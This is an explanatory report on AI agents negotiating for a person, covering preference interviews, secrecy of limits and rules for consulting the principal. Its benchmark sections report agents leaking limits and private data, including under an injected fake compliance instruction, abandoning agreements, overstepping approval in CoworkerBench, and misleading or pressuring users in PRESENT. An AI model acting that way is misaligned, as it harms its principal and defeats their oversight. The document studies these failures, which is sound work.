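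Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent had learned about a person's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as the person's.

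Ten books make 45 pairs, and a random ranking would get half of them right on average. A rank correlation called Kendall's tau puts this on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order throughout:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order = 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22

Anthropic called the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for an agent's choices, because the agent would get two in every five pairs wrong. The score also treats all pairs alike, even though confusing someone's first and fifth choices might do harm, while confusing their eighth and ninth does none if they would never take either book home.

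According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly. This evidence comes from colleagues swapping books, where few people have much to lose, but it suggests Ana would gain more from a better interview than from an agent that haggles better.

### Free text, ratings and clicks

Shops and streaming services have long learned people's preferences by watching what they do instead of interviewing them. The resulting records are plentiful and require no effort from the user. The recommender system in *CTRL-Rec* (2025) uses both *revealed* preferences (clicks, likes and replies) and *stated* ones (requests in ordinary language).

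Preferences are hard to infer from past choices when people have had few options. If Ana drives into town every day because there is no bus, an agent that relied on her travel history might conclude that she loves driving and negotiate for free parking. Her past choices also can't show what she would refuse, since she may never have been offered it. Even when she has a real choice between two packages, the agent can't tell which difference decided it if they differ in several ways.

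Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared the two kinds of information directly in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*. They predicted people's preferences from three sources:

- a record of which items each person had interacted with
- a free-text description of the person's preferences
- a table of features that a language model had extracted from that description

Systems usually learn from a record of interactions through *collaborative filtering*, which recommends what people with similar histories have liked. Predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering when there was little history, and they remained competitive as the history grew. The table kept most of the useful information in the text, and combining the history, text and table worked best.

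Ana's panel will always have little history, because nobody has rated a hundred town budgets. So the results favour letting her describe what she wants, and suggest her agent can turn the description into a table without losing much. But Cruz and colleagues were predicting which items people prefer, and a table can do that well without including how much of the library Ana would give up for the bus.

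People can also read a profile of themselves if it is written in text. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts text profiles with profiles made of numbers inside one model, which nobody can interpret and which are hard to move to another model. Ana could see at once that "opposes parking charges" was wrong, but she would find it harder to notice a tradeoff the profile never mentioned.

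A small experiment on app screen design suggests that such gaps matter. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 12 participants wrote short profiles of their taste (median length 28 words) and chose between pairs of designs. A model that learned from these choices picked better designs for them than one that judged the same designs from the profiles. It came first in 96.8% of reruns in which the researchers redrew the participants at random. The profiles also helped, but less, perhaps because a description can leave open a conflict that a choice forces people to settle. For example, someone can ask for a "clean but informative" design without deciding which quality matters more on a crowded screen.

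Refusals need special care in text profiles. If a profile contains "library, Saturday, closing", an agent needs to know whether Ana wants that or dreads it. *Textual User Taste* (2026), which covers a large recommender system that writes profiles from people's behaviour, reports that positive requests can steer a profile, but that explicit rules are needed for negation, changes of mind, and conflicts between what people say and what they do. The system also has to record where each piece of information came from.

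Researchers can ask about dislikes separately. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), participants wrote one description of the films they liked and another of those they disliked, and named five examples of each. But disliking a film is much weaker than having a red line, since most people would sit through a film they dislike for a friend.

### Choosing the next question

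A fixed questionnaire wastes questions on things that the person doesn't care about or that earlier answers have already made clear. If an agent thinks there is a probability p that Ana will say yes, her answer gives it, on average, this much information, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no question gives the agent 1 bit of information if it thinks both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.29 bits on average if it is already 95% sure of the answer. It would need to ask three or four questions of the second kind to learn as much as from one of the first. The agent should also prefer questions whose answers could change what it does in the meeting. It might be very unsure whether Ana likes the colour of the buses, but it doesn't need to ask, because nobody will be negotiating the colour.

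Training a model to choose good questions has proved difficult, as Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*. A task may involve dozens of possible preferences, but each user cares about only a few, and the agent doesn't know which. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, but here the reward comes only at the end of the conversation, so it carries little information about which question helped. In practice, models trained this way settle into a fixed list of questions and ignore the answers.

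Bose and colleagues instead have the system learn in advance how preferences tend to go together, then update its estimate for each user as the answers come in. If people who want weekend buses usually want late buses too, the agent can learn about both from one answer. The method risks misjudging unusual people, whose preferences on questions the agent skips may not fit the pattern.

The design experiment also chose its questions as it went along, and each of the 12 participants saw a different sequence. The system that Eichelbeck and colleagues built for people looking for a flat starts with an interview, which gives it a first estimate of what the person wants. It then refines that estimate by having the person choose between pairs of flats.

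### Do the questions create the answers?

All of this assumes that Ana has preferences for the agent to discover. Low and Duys give an example that makes this doubtful. A parent will lean towards banning social media for under-15s if an agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The example is hypothetical, but a series of experiments shows that how a question is asked can affect people's stated preferences even between simple bets.

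In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

A safer bet and a long shot can be worth almost the same on average, such as $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when they saw the two together, but asked for more money to give up the long shot when they priced each one separately. In one experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. These *preference reversals* also appeared among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who had hoped to explain them away, found them too. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount at stake, while choosing draws attention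 to the chance of winning.

A person's answers can depend on how an agent asks about their preferences, which is a serious problem for the agent. If Ana prefers the bus when the agent asks one way and the library when it asks another, there may be no fact about which she really prefers. Whoever writes the questions then has some control over which preference the agent attributes to her.

One reply is that the effect has limits. Lichtenstein and Slovic used bets of nearly equal value, and a change of wording would presumably not make people prefer $4 to $40. Ana would probably want some kind of bus however fairly the question was put, but her choice between weekend buses and Saturday opening might change, since her table separates them by only 0.03. An agent can therefore trust her clear preferences more than her narrow ones. But on issues she has never thought about, even a large preference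 may depend on how the question is asked.

Experience can also make reversals go away. In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with participants so that each reversal lost the participants money, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. Ana gets no such practice, because the town won't repeat the same budget decision.

Slovic and Lichtenstein themselves gave the most useful reply in 1993, in a paper with Robin Gregory. They accepted that people often build their values while answering, and compared a good interviewer to an architect rather than an archaeologist. On this view, the agent should help Ana build an answer she can defend by asking in more than one way, showing her where her answers conflict, and letting her settle the conflict. Doing this neutrally is hard because the agent also chooses which conflicts to show her. Keeping the questions with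 the answers would at least let someone else check whether the agent had steered her.

Voting has the same problem. Somebody has to write the ballot question, and the voter can't ask for different wording.

### An interview with Ana

The following interview is an invented example that uses the numbers from Ana's table. It might take 15 minutes. Before it starts, the agent reads the panel's agenda to learn the possible outcomes on each issue.

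The agent first asks how the three services affect her week. She says that her car is old and she would like to get to work without it, that she takes her son to the library on Saturdays, and that she accepts parking charges as a way to pay for the bus. It records these reasons along with her positions.

The agent then measures her priorities by swing weighting. The points she assigns give the familiar weights of 0.6 for the bus, 0.3 for the library and 0.1 for parking.

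The agent then asks for the highest daily parking charge she would accept to keep the library open on Saturdays instead of shut all weekend. She says £3. A few questions later, it asks her to choose between Saturday opening with a £4 charge and no weekend opening with free parking. She picks Saturday opening, although £4 is above the limit she gave earlier. The choice is consistent with her weights, because Saturday opening is worth 0.15 to her and free parking 0.10.

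So the agent shows her both answers and asks which one to use. Ana explains that £3 was her idea of a fair price for parking. She hadn't really been thinking about the library, and she would pay the £4. If the agent had asked only for a price, it would have given up her Saturdays for less than they were worth to her.

It also asks whether she would give up Saturday opening to turn a weekday bus into a daily one. By her numbers she should say yes, since 0.18 is slightly more than 0.15. She says no, then says it might depend on whether her son still wants to go by then. The agent doesn't press her for a figure and marks this trade to bring back to her. When it asks whether Sunday opening would be worth less to her without a Sunday bus, she says no, because she can walk to the library, so the agent can simply add her values for those two issues.

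To find her reservation value, the agent offers her a package with no bus, full weekend opening and a £4 charge. She only slightly prefers it to this year's arrangements. That fits her table, where this package scores 0.30 and no deal scores 0.25, with no other package in between.

To find her red lines, the agent shows her packages with unusual terms. In one, the bus has advertisements on its sides, and she doesn't mind. In another, a company pays for weekend buses in return for records of where each passenger travels, and she says she would never agree to that. The agent asks whether her answer would change if the company could get the records elsewhere. She says it wouldn't, so the agent stops asking about it. Its last question is what she would want if everyone else disagreed with her about Saturdays.

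Finally, the agent reads its record back to her in terms of what it would do, such as "I would accept £4 parking to keep the library open on Saturdays." Part of the record looks like this:

| Type | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Bus 0.6, library 0.3, parking 0.1, for the outcomes on this agenda | Her points |
| Tradeoff | Accept £4 parking to keep Saturday opening | Her choice, which she preferred to her earlier answer of £3 |
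| Tradeoff | Ask before giving up Saturday opening for weekend buses | She gave an uncertain answer |
| Reservation value | 0.30, the worst package she would still take over no deal (no deal itself is worth 0.25) | Her choice between that package and no deal |
| Red line | No sale of passengers' travel records, even if the company could get them elsewhere | She refused a specific offer and a follow-up |
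| Reason | Accepts parking charges because they pay for the bus | Her own words |
| Unknown | Any kind of term she hasn't considered, such as a company's name on the library | No question covered it |

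## Whether agents use and protect what they know

Even if the interview gives Ana's agent an accurate record of what she wants, the agent can fail her in two ways during the meeting. It may ignore the record when it bargains, or it may tell the panel things that the other members can use against her.

### Knowing the priorities but not using them

To find out whether agents use what they know, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had one AI agent buy a car from another. The contract had ten terms, such as price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each agent had private weights for them. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each version ran 100 times. A score of 0 is the worst deal an agent could accept, and 1 is its ideal:

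| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Here the buyer did better when the seller knew what the buyer wanted, even though a seller should be able to use that knowledge to charge more. The seller's loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained.

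The agents had understood the list. Their written reasoning usually named the other side's main priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, although sellers were slower to do so. To find out what went wrong after that, Cosentino and colleagues measured two things about each new offer:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ

Here Δ is the change in the agent's offer on one term, and d is +1 or −1, the direction the agent thinks the other side wants that term to move. The second sum covers the agent's own K most important terms, and sign(θ) is the direction it wants each of them to move. A good trade makes both numbers positive. Suppose Ana's two most important terms are the bus and the library. If her agent offers Carla a higher parking charge and asks for a daily bus in the same offer, it concedes on one term and gains on another. If it offers the higher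 charge and changes nothing else, its own gain is zero.

In the experiment, when an agent made a concession, its own gain was typically near zero or negative. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who got their preference, within $1,000 on average.

The final price also had little to do with how much either side cared about price. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, it depended far more on the first price proposed. If Ana's panel behaved like this, the parking charge would depend mainly on the first figure proposed. Her agent should therefore work out its opening offer from her weights before the meeting, so that it doesn't just adjust someone else's number.

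The researchers then made each agent write down what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this brought the deals no closer to the best available trades, and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. A model can fill in such a template without looking for a better trade. An ordinary program could do that search for Ana by scoring all 27 packages with her weights, and the language model could then explain the chosen offer to the panel. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may bargain better.

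### Do stronger models do better?

Stronger models are clearly better at respecting a limit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and each was instructed to refuse any deal that would lose it money on average.

The buyer has to calculate that limit. Suppose it orders 80 units to resell at $60 each, and demand averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer will sell only about 76 on average, because demand is sometimes below 80 and the buyer can't sell more than 80 when demand is higher. The order is worth about $4,560. A buyer that multiplies 80 by 60 gets $4,800 and might agree to pay $4,700.

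When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the three weakest made a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max). GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason before they answer, made nearly all of the money-losing deals.

A stronger model doesn't always get its principal a larger share. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, but Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to the other two flagships, while Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% as a seller.

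A group decision makes it harder to turn good information into a deal. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, set up something close to Ana's panel, with five parties and five issues. Each party had private scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum total it should accept, and a package needed four of the five votes. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail. Without any further help, the models did as follows:

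| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning made agents much more likely to respect their own minimum, but Grok and Gemini then missed many good deals. Every game had at least seven packages that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote.

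When the agents rated one another after each game, they identified the saboteur within a few games. The ratings alone didn't significantly raise the number of deals. But in one set of games, Grok reached a deal 45.5% of the time without ratings and 68.5% of the time with ratings and instructions on how to use them. Gemini improved less. It most often failed because one honest agent joined the saboteur in rejecting an acceptable package, hoping for a better one. This wasn't entirely the model's fault, because some agents had instructions to hold out for more than their minimum.

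An agent may also agree to a good plan and then not follow it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini or Qwen 3.5 Flash, divide materials for their private projects. The agents exchanged messages and then placed their orders at the same time, and neither earned anything if their combined orders exceeded the supply. The researchers used only problems that each model could solve alone with full information. Yet when the agents' goals conflicted most, two copies of Sonnet found the best joint plan in only 27.5% of rounds, and two copies of GPT-5 mini in 38.4%.

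Agents ordered too much in 15.7% of all rounds. A model that reviewed the conversations classified 41.7% of these rounds as cases where an agent had abandoned an agreement. In a test with one pair of models, showing both agents each other's projects from the start reduced excess orders from 12.3% of rounds to 8.1%. But the rate of abandoned agreements barely changed, and the pair didn't find the best plan any more often. So even if Ana and Carla told each other everything, their agents might still fail to keep a bargain. Ana's agent should write down each provisional agreement and check its final vote against that list.

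### What a revealed limit costs

By her table, Ana would accept a parking charge of up to £7.20 a day to have buses at weekends as well as on weekdays. Suppose the other members would agree to this for any charge of at least £3. Both sides gain from a charge between those two figures, and Ana's share of the possible gain is:

share = (7.20 − charge) ÷ (7.20 − 3)

At £4.50, she gets 64% of the gain from the deal. If her agent tells the panel that she could go up to £7.20, the others have no reason to settle for less. At £7.20 her share is zero, so she is no better off with the weekend buses than without them.

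Liu built SovereignNegotiation-Bench to measure this kind of loss, among others. It has 252 situations, such as disputing a hospital bill, getting a deposit back from a landlord or selling a used item. Each comes in seven versions with different tactics, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The agent receives a two-threshold mandate like Ana's, along with some documents and private facts about its principal. It then has five duties, which Liu took from American agency law:

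| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accept nothing worse than the current reservation value |
| Obedience | Ask before taking any step that needs approval |
| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts private |
| Candour | Make no false factual claims |
| Diligence | Use the available remedies, such as asking for a supervisor |

An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. In a tenth of the scenarios, the right outcome is to walk away.

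The other side's offers follow fixed rules. After each rejection it moves part of the way towards its own limit, and it goes further if the agent produces useful evidence or asks for a supervisor. If the agent reveals its principal's reservation value, the other side offers exactly that value and makes no better offer. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as a deadline, the other side gives up no more than half of the possible gain.

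A careful agent that followed simple written rules achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios and captured 0.70 of the possible gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the reservation value and changed nothing else, the agent's average gain fell to 0.00.

The 17 language models achieved faithful success in between 6% and 75% of scenarios. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B did best, while Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-2B were at the bottom. Their average depended on the tactic:

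| Tactic | What the other side does | Average faithful success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bargains cooperatively | 38% |
| Lowball | Opens with a poor offer and concedes slowly | 30% |
| Stonewalling | Falsely says that its offer is final | 29% |
| Extraction | Invents a reason to ask for a private fact or the limit | 35% |
| False urgency | Pretends that the offer is about to expire | 37% |
| False authority | Cites a made-up law or policy | 38% |
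| Injection | Puts an instruction for the agent in its message | 25% |

False deadlines and invented rules made little difference, but injected instructions did a lot of harm. In reply to a fake automated compliance check, Gemma-4-12B gave its principal's passport number and home address. A neighbour could try the same trick on Ana's panel with a note saying that all AI agents must state their principal's maximum before the vote.

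All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it. Nemotron revealed the limit in 80% of its negotiations and accepted a worse deal in 3%. Some disclosures sounded like tough bargaining. An agent seeking a $165 credit from a broadband company said its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got exactly that amount.

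The fall from 0.70 to zero is a worst case, because Liu's rules make the other side exploit a revealed limit perfectly. Liu points out that today's language models often fail to exploit it, much as the informed sellers failed to profit from knowing what car buyers wanted. But a person or an ordinary program could easily offer £7.20 once Ana's agent had named it. Liu also added a sentence revealing the limit to the first messages of two language models. When the agent's own message had not already revealed the limit and the agent still reached a deal, it lost about 0.30 of the possible gain. The added sentence also made a deal less likely, by 18 percentage points for one model and 11 for the other.

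Liu tried better instructions on only one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and they didn't solve the problem. With a checklist of the duties, faithful success stayed at 30%. The defensive instructions from PrincipalBench reduced disclosures, but they also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. A program that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't stop the agent from revealing secrets. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a related test of personal agents that act through platforms whose interests differ from the user's, found that neither a checklist nor a firewall brought agents much closer to the performance of a simple rule-based agent.

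Liu tested only open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, and most ran without reasoning. Much stronger models still have trouble keeping secrets. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, a day's work in simulated companies. The three strongest setups failed 31.4% of the checks on keeping confidences, but only 8.3% of the other checks. Models' scores on a general capability index correlated at 0.87 with their results on the other checks, but at only 0.30 with their results on confidences. More reasoning led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back.

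The result on confidences rests on only 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the grading less often on these than on the rest. Still, an agent could easily make the most common mistake of discretion on Ana's panel, which was to reveal a secret while refusing to share it. If the agent said "I can't tell you how much more Ana would pay," everyone would learn that she would pay more.

Models may do this because their training as assistants rewards being open and agreeable. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) links such habits to revealing too much too early, conceding too much and preferring any agreement to none. It describes further training on six kinds of negotiation to change them.

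### What Ana's agent can tell the panel

An agent that revealed nothing would avoid these losses, but it might also miss the trade between the bus line and the parking fee.

Ana's agent can look for that trade without giving any amounts. It can say that the bus line matters more to Ana than the fee, and ask which matters more to Carla. If Carla's agent answers that the fee does, they can agree on the bus line and the fee together. Neither agent needs to know that the bus line is worth 60 points to Ana and avoiding the fee is worth 25.

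Those amounts would help Carla's agent ask for more. Suppose Carla also wants the library shut at weekends, and Saturday opening is worth 15 points to Ana. Without a deal, Ana has no bus line, no fee and Saturday opening, worth 25 + 15 = 40 points. The trade would give her 60 + 15 = 75 points. If Carla's agent knows all this, it can insist on closing the library at weekends too, because Ana would still have 60 points, 20 more than without a deal. If it knows only that Ana puts the bus line first, it can make the same demand, but it risks losing a trade that is good for Carla.

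Even revealing the order of Ana's priorities is risky, because a member could then pretend to oppose the bus line and demand a concession for accepting it. Her agent can limit this risk by exchanging priorities one at a time, or by making several offers at once that are equally good for her.

The agent must also avoid revealing Ana's limit through the pattern of its offers. Suppose it offers parking charges of £4, £5.60, £6.40 and £6.80, each time moving halfway to her limit. The increases are £1.60, 80p and 40p. Anyone who notices that each is half the one before can work out that the remaining increases will add up to 40p, so her limit must be £7.20. Liu's tests don't count this kind of leak. A safer agent would concede only when it got something in return, and it wouldn't use a formula based on her limit to decide how much to concede.

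Ana's other information needs similar care:

| What the agent knows | Should it tell the panel? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which issues matter most to Ana | Usually, in exchange for the same information | They may find a trade |
| Her exact weights and rates | No | Others can calculate how much more she would give up |
| The worst deal she would accept | No | Others can offer exactly that |
| The value above which it can accept without asking | No | Others can aim for that value |
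| She won't accept a sale of travel records | Yes, if someone raises it | The panel can stop discussing packages she would never accept |
| She wants to take the bus to work | Yes | Others can suggest a suitable route or timetable |
| Her car is old | No | It shows how badly she needs a deal |
| She takes her son to the library on Saturdays | Only with her permission | It may persuade people, but it is about her family |

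Reasons are the hardest to sort. Some help the others find a better option. Carla's worry about noise could do this for the bus route, and Ana's wish to commute by bus is useful in the same way. Her old car explains that wish, but the others would mostly learn from it that holding out would hurt her. The case for sharing reasons is stronger when the panel is deliberating rather than bargaining, because members can't respond to reasons they haven't heard.

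An agent can keep a person's limit private without lying about it. It can say at the start that it won't discuss limits on any issue, and then refuse even when the answer would be harmless. If it refused only when the answer was awkward, the other side could infer the answer from the refusal.

A developer could also keep Ana's limits in a separate program that checks a proposed package and returns only "accept", "refuse" or "ask Ana". The language model would talk to the panel without access to the limits, so it would have no number to reveal. Planning would be harder without information about how much room it had, and the model would still need careful rules about how often to concede.

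### Why deals and surplus are poor measures of representation

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which Payne, Epperson and colleagues released in 2026, tests agents that know exactly what their user wants. In one task, the agent manages a calendar and has a score from 0 to 1 for how much the user likes each time slot. Another agent that prefers the slots in the opposite order asks for a meeting. In the other, the agent buys a product and knows the highest price the user would pay.

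Payne and colleagues measured the share of the possible gain that the agent won for its user, as in the parking example. They also measured "due diligence", which is how often the agent made the same choice as a simple program that checks the relevant information, opens with an offer that suits the user and concedes only after trying better options. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

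| | Careless process | Careful process |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Poor outcome** | Negligent | Ineffective |

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all the tasks, but when shopping they typically paid close to the most the user would accept. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of the purchases, while the other three were careful but ineffective in about 90%. The agents did better at scheduling, where Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of the tasks, but they often missed the best available time. Telling GPT-5.4 to push for the best outcome raised its share of the gain by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases, but GPT-4.1 hardly improved.

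Counting deals would have hidden nearly all of this. Measuring the gain, or *surplus*, is better, but it still misses a lot. Suppose Ana's agent is bargaining over the weekend buses again:

| What the agent does | Deal? | Ana's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bargains carefully and settles at £4.50 | Yes | 0.64 |
| Reveals her limit and settles at £7.20 | Yes | 0 |
| Accepts the first offer without checking it, which happens to be £3.50 | Yes | 0.88 |
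| Gets £3.50 by telling the panel about her son's health without permission | Yes | 0.88 |
| Walks away because the others won't go below £8 | No | 0 |

The agent represents her well in the first and last rows, though the last row has no deal and no surplus. A careless agent and one that betrayed a confidence get the two highest scores.

The same thing happened in Liu's tests. The models that made more deals also tended to have more faithful successes, so the deal rate was a reasonable way to compare models, but it didn't show whether any particular deal was sound. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% breached loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The breach rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Of the agreements with a breach, 29% still gave the principal a better result than the reservation value, so a check on surplus alone would have passed them.

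A surplus score is also only as good as the weights used to calculate it. Microsoft acknowledges that its measures ignore relationships, so an agent gets full credit for driving a hard bargain with someone the user will need next week. Both of its tasks also give the two sides opposite interests, so they measure how well an agent can claim value from the other side, but not whether it would find a trade that helps both Ana and Carla.

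A model reviewing an agent's transcript can miss most failures when it isn't told what to check. Barres and colleagues gave five models transcripts of simulated workdays and asked only whether the agent had done a good job. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed at least one specific check. In one failed task, GPT-6.2 Astra had offered an advertiser a broadcast slot before the sales manager approved it. All the reviewing models approved of how Astra had handled the day, and many described the offer and defended it.

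Ana, or a model that reads transcripts for her, should therefore check whether the agent revealed her limit or accepted something it should have asked about, and what it got for her in return for giving way on parking.

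## When the agent should ask, and when it may decide

Even after a good interview, the panel will eventually discuss something the interview didn't cover. Suppose a company offers to pay for late-evening buses if the town puts the company's name on the library. Ana has never thought about this, so under her two-threshold mandate the agent is supposed to ask her. But she is at work, and if the agent messages her about every new idea, she might as well attend the meeting herself.

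### A rule for asking

The agent can decide by comparing what it expects from accepting, refusing and asking. Let p be the chance that Ana would refuse the offer if she knew about it. If the agent accepts an offer she would have accepted, she gains G. If it accepts one she would have refused, she loses L. Asking costs c, which covers the interruption and the delay. Counting a refusal as zero, the three choices are worth on average:

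accept: (1 − p)G − pL

refuse: 0

ask: (1 − p)G − c

Asking gets her the gain G if she says yes and spares her the loss L if she says no, but the burden of asking, c, applies either way. Asking is therefore better than accepting without asking when the expected loss, pL, is more than c, and better than refusing without asking when the expected gain, (1 − p)G, is more than c.

Say the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana would refuse. The late buses are worth 20 points to her if she doesn't mind the name, the deal would cost her 100 if she does, and a question costs 3:

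| | She would accept (90%) | She would refuse (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 17 | −3 | 15 |

The agent should ask even though it is 90% sure of her answer. With these values, asking is best whenever p is between 3% and 85%.

The agent's estimate of p may be wrong, and underestimating p loses more points here than overestimating it. If the agent thinks the chance is 2% when it is really 10%, it will accept without asking and lose 7 points on average. With those two figures swapped, it will ask needlessly and lose only 1 point on average.

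A deadline can change whether the agent should ask. If the offer has a 50% chance of lapsing before Ana replies, asking is worth only 0.5 × 18 − 3 = 6 points, less than accepting. This gives the company a reason to invent a deadline.

The agent can also save up small questions and ask them together. Three questions worth 2 points each don't separately justify a 3-point interruption, but one message containing all three does.

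The rule doesn't suit red lines, because it assigns the loss a finite value. An agent using it would skip the question whenever p was below 3%. Ana may be happy with that for a sign on a building but not for her neighbours' travel records. If a new term might plausibly cross a red line, the agent should ask without doing the calculation.

### Choosing questions during a negotiation

Baarslag and Kaisers gave a more general version of the rule in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (2017), before language models could negotiate. A question is worth as much as the answer is expected to improve the agent's result, and the agent should ask only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. For the library's name, the expected improvement is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)G, which is 10 points.

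In their example, Alice's agent trades energy with her neighbours. It can offer a neighbour part of her battery now or some energy in 15 minutes. The second deal is worth between 0.5 and 1 to her, and the agent can ask whether it is worth more than 0.75. If she says no, its average value falls to 0.625.

If the battery deal is worth 0.6, the agent will offer the energy deal first whatever she answers, so the question is worthless. If it is worth 0.7, a "no" makes the battery deal the better offer. The question is then worth at most 0.0375, and less if the neighbour might reject the offers.

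Baarslag and Kaisers tested this rule in simulated negotiations against agents that always asked the question whose answer was closest to a fifty-fifty guess. Such questions give the most information in bits, but agents that asked them did worse at every penalty for asking that was tested. An agent can learn a lot about Ana from questions that have no effect on her deal. However, the simulated users always answered truthfully and their answers didn't depend on how a question was worded, whereas real people's answers often do.

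When several offers are on the table, the agent also has to choose which to ask about first. In 2015, Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, solved this by treating each offer as a closed box with an unknown prize inside, which costs something to open. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown in 1979 that the best strategy is to give each box an index z, which solves:

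∫ (x − z) dF(x) = c, for x from z upwards

Here F describes how likely each possible value x is, allowing for the chance that the other side refuses. The index is the sure value at which the box is only just worth opening. The agent keeps opening the box with the highest index until it has a value higher than any remaining index.

In their example, an agent is buying software for someone. No deal is worth 0.2, and each question costs 0.2:

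| Offer | Value to the buyer | Chance the seller agrees | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

A and B have the same average value, but the agent asks about A first because A could turn out to be excellent. If A is worth more than 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent asks about C and proposes C.

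Baarslag and Gerding don't let their agent propose or accept any offer whose value it hasn't confirmed with the user, because the offer might be worse than no deal. Confirming each one would be tedious with 27 packages. They point out that when preferences are additive, asking about the weights would be more efficient, since one answer helps to value many packages. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2024), in *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation*, worked out how to choose questions for one kind of additive preference. The agent also doesn't need a complete model of the user's preferences. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations* (2025) makes this point about a mediator, which only has to find an outcome that is good for both sides.

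### What happens when the principal takes part

All of this assumes that consulting Ana helps and that the agent tells her the truth. Pan and colleagues tested both assumptions in October 2026 with a framework called PRESENT. They ran 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games. Five games were about a single sum, such as the price of a bicycle or how to split $100. In the other two, the players divided a set of items that they valued differently, and each player's valuations were private.

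In half the runs, the agent worked alone with its user's preferences in its instructions. In the other half, a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, briefed the agent, answered its questions and had to consent to the final deal. Further runs limited what the user contributed:

| What the user does | Change in payout compared with no user | Games in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
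|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Briefs the agent, then leaves everything to it | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Leaves everything to it from the start | −0.3% (not significant) | 8.6% |

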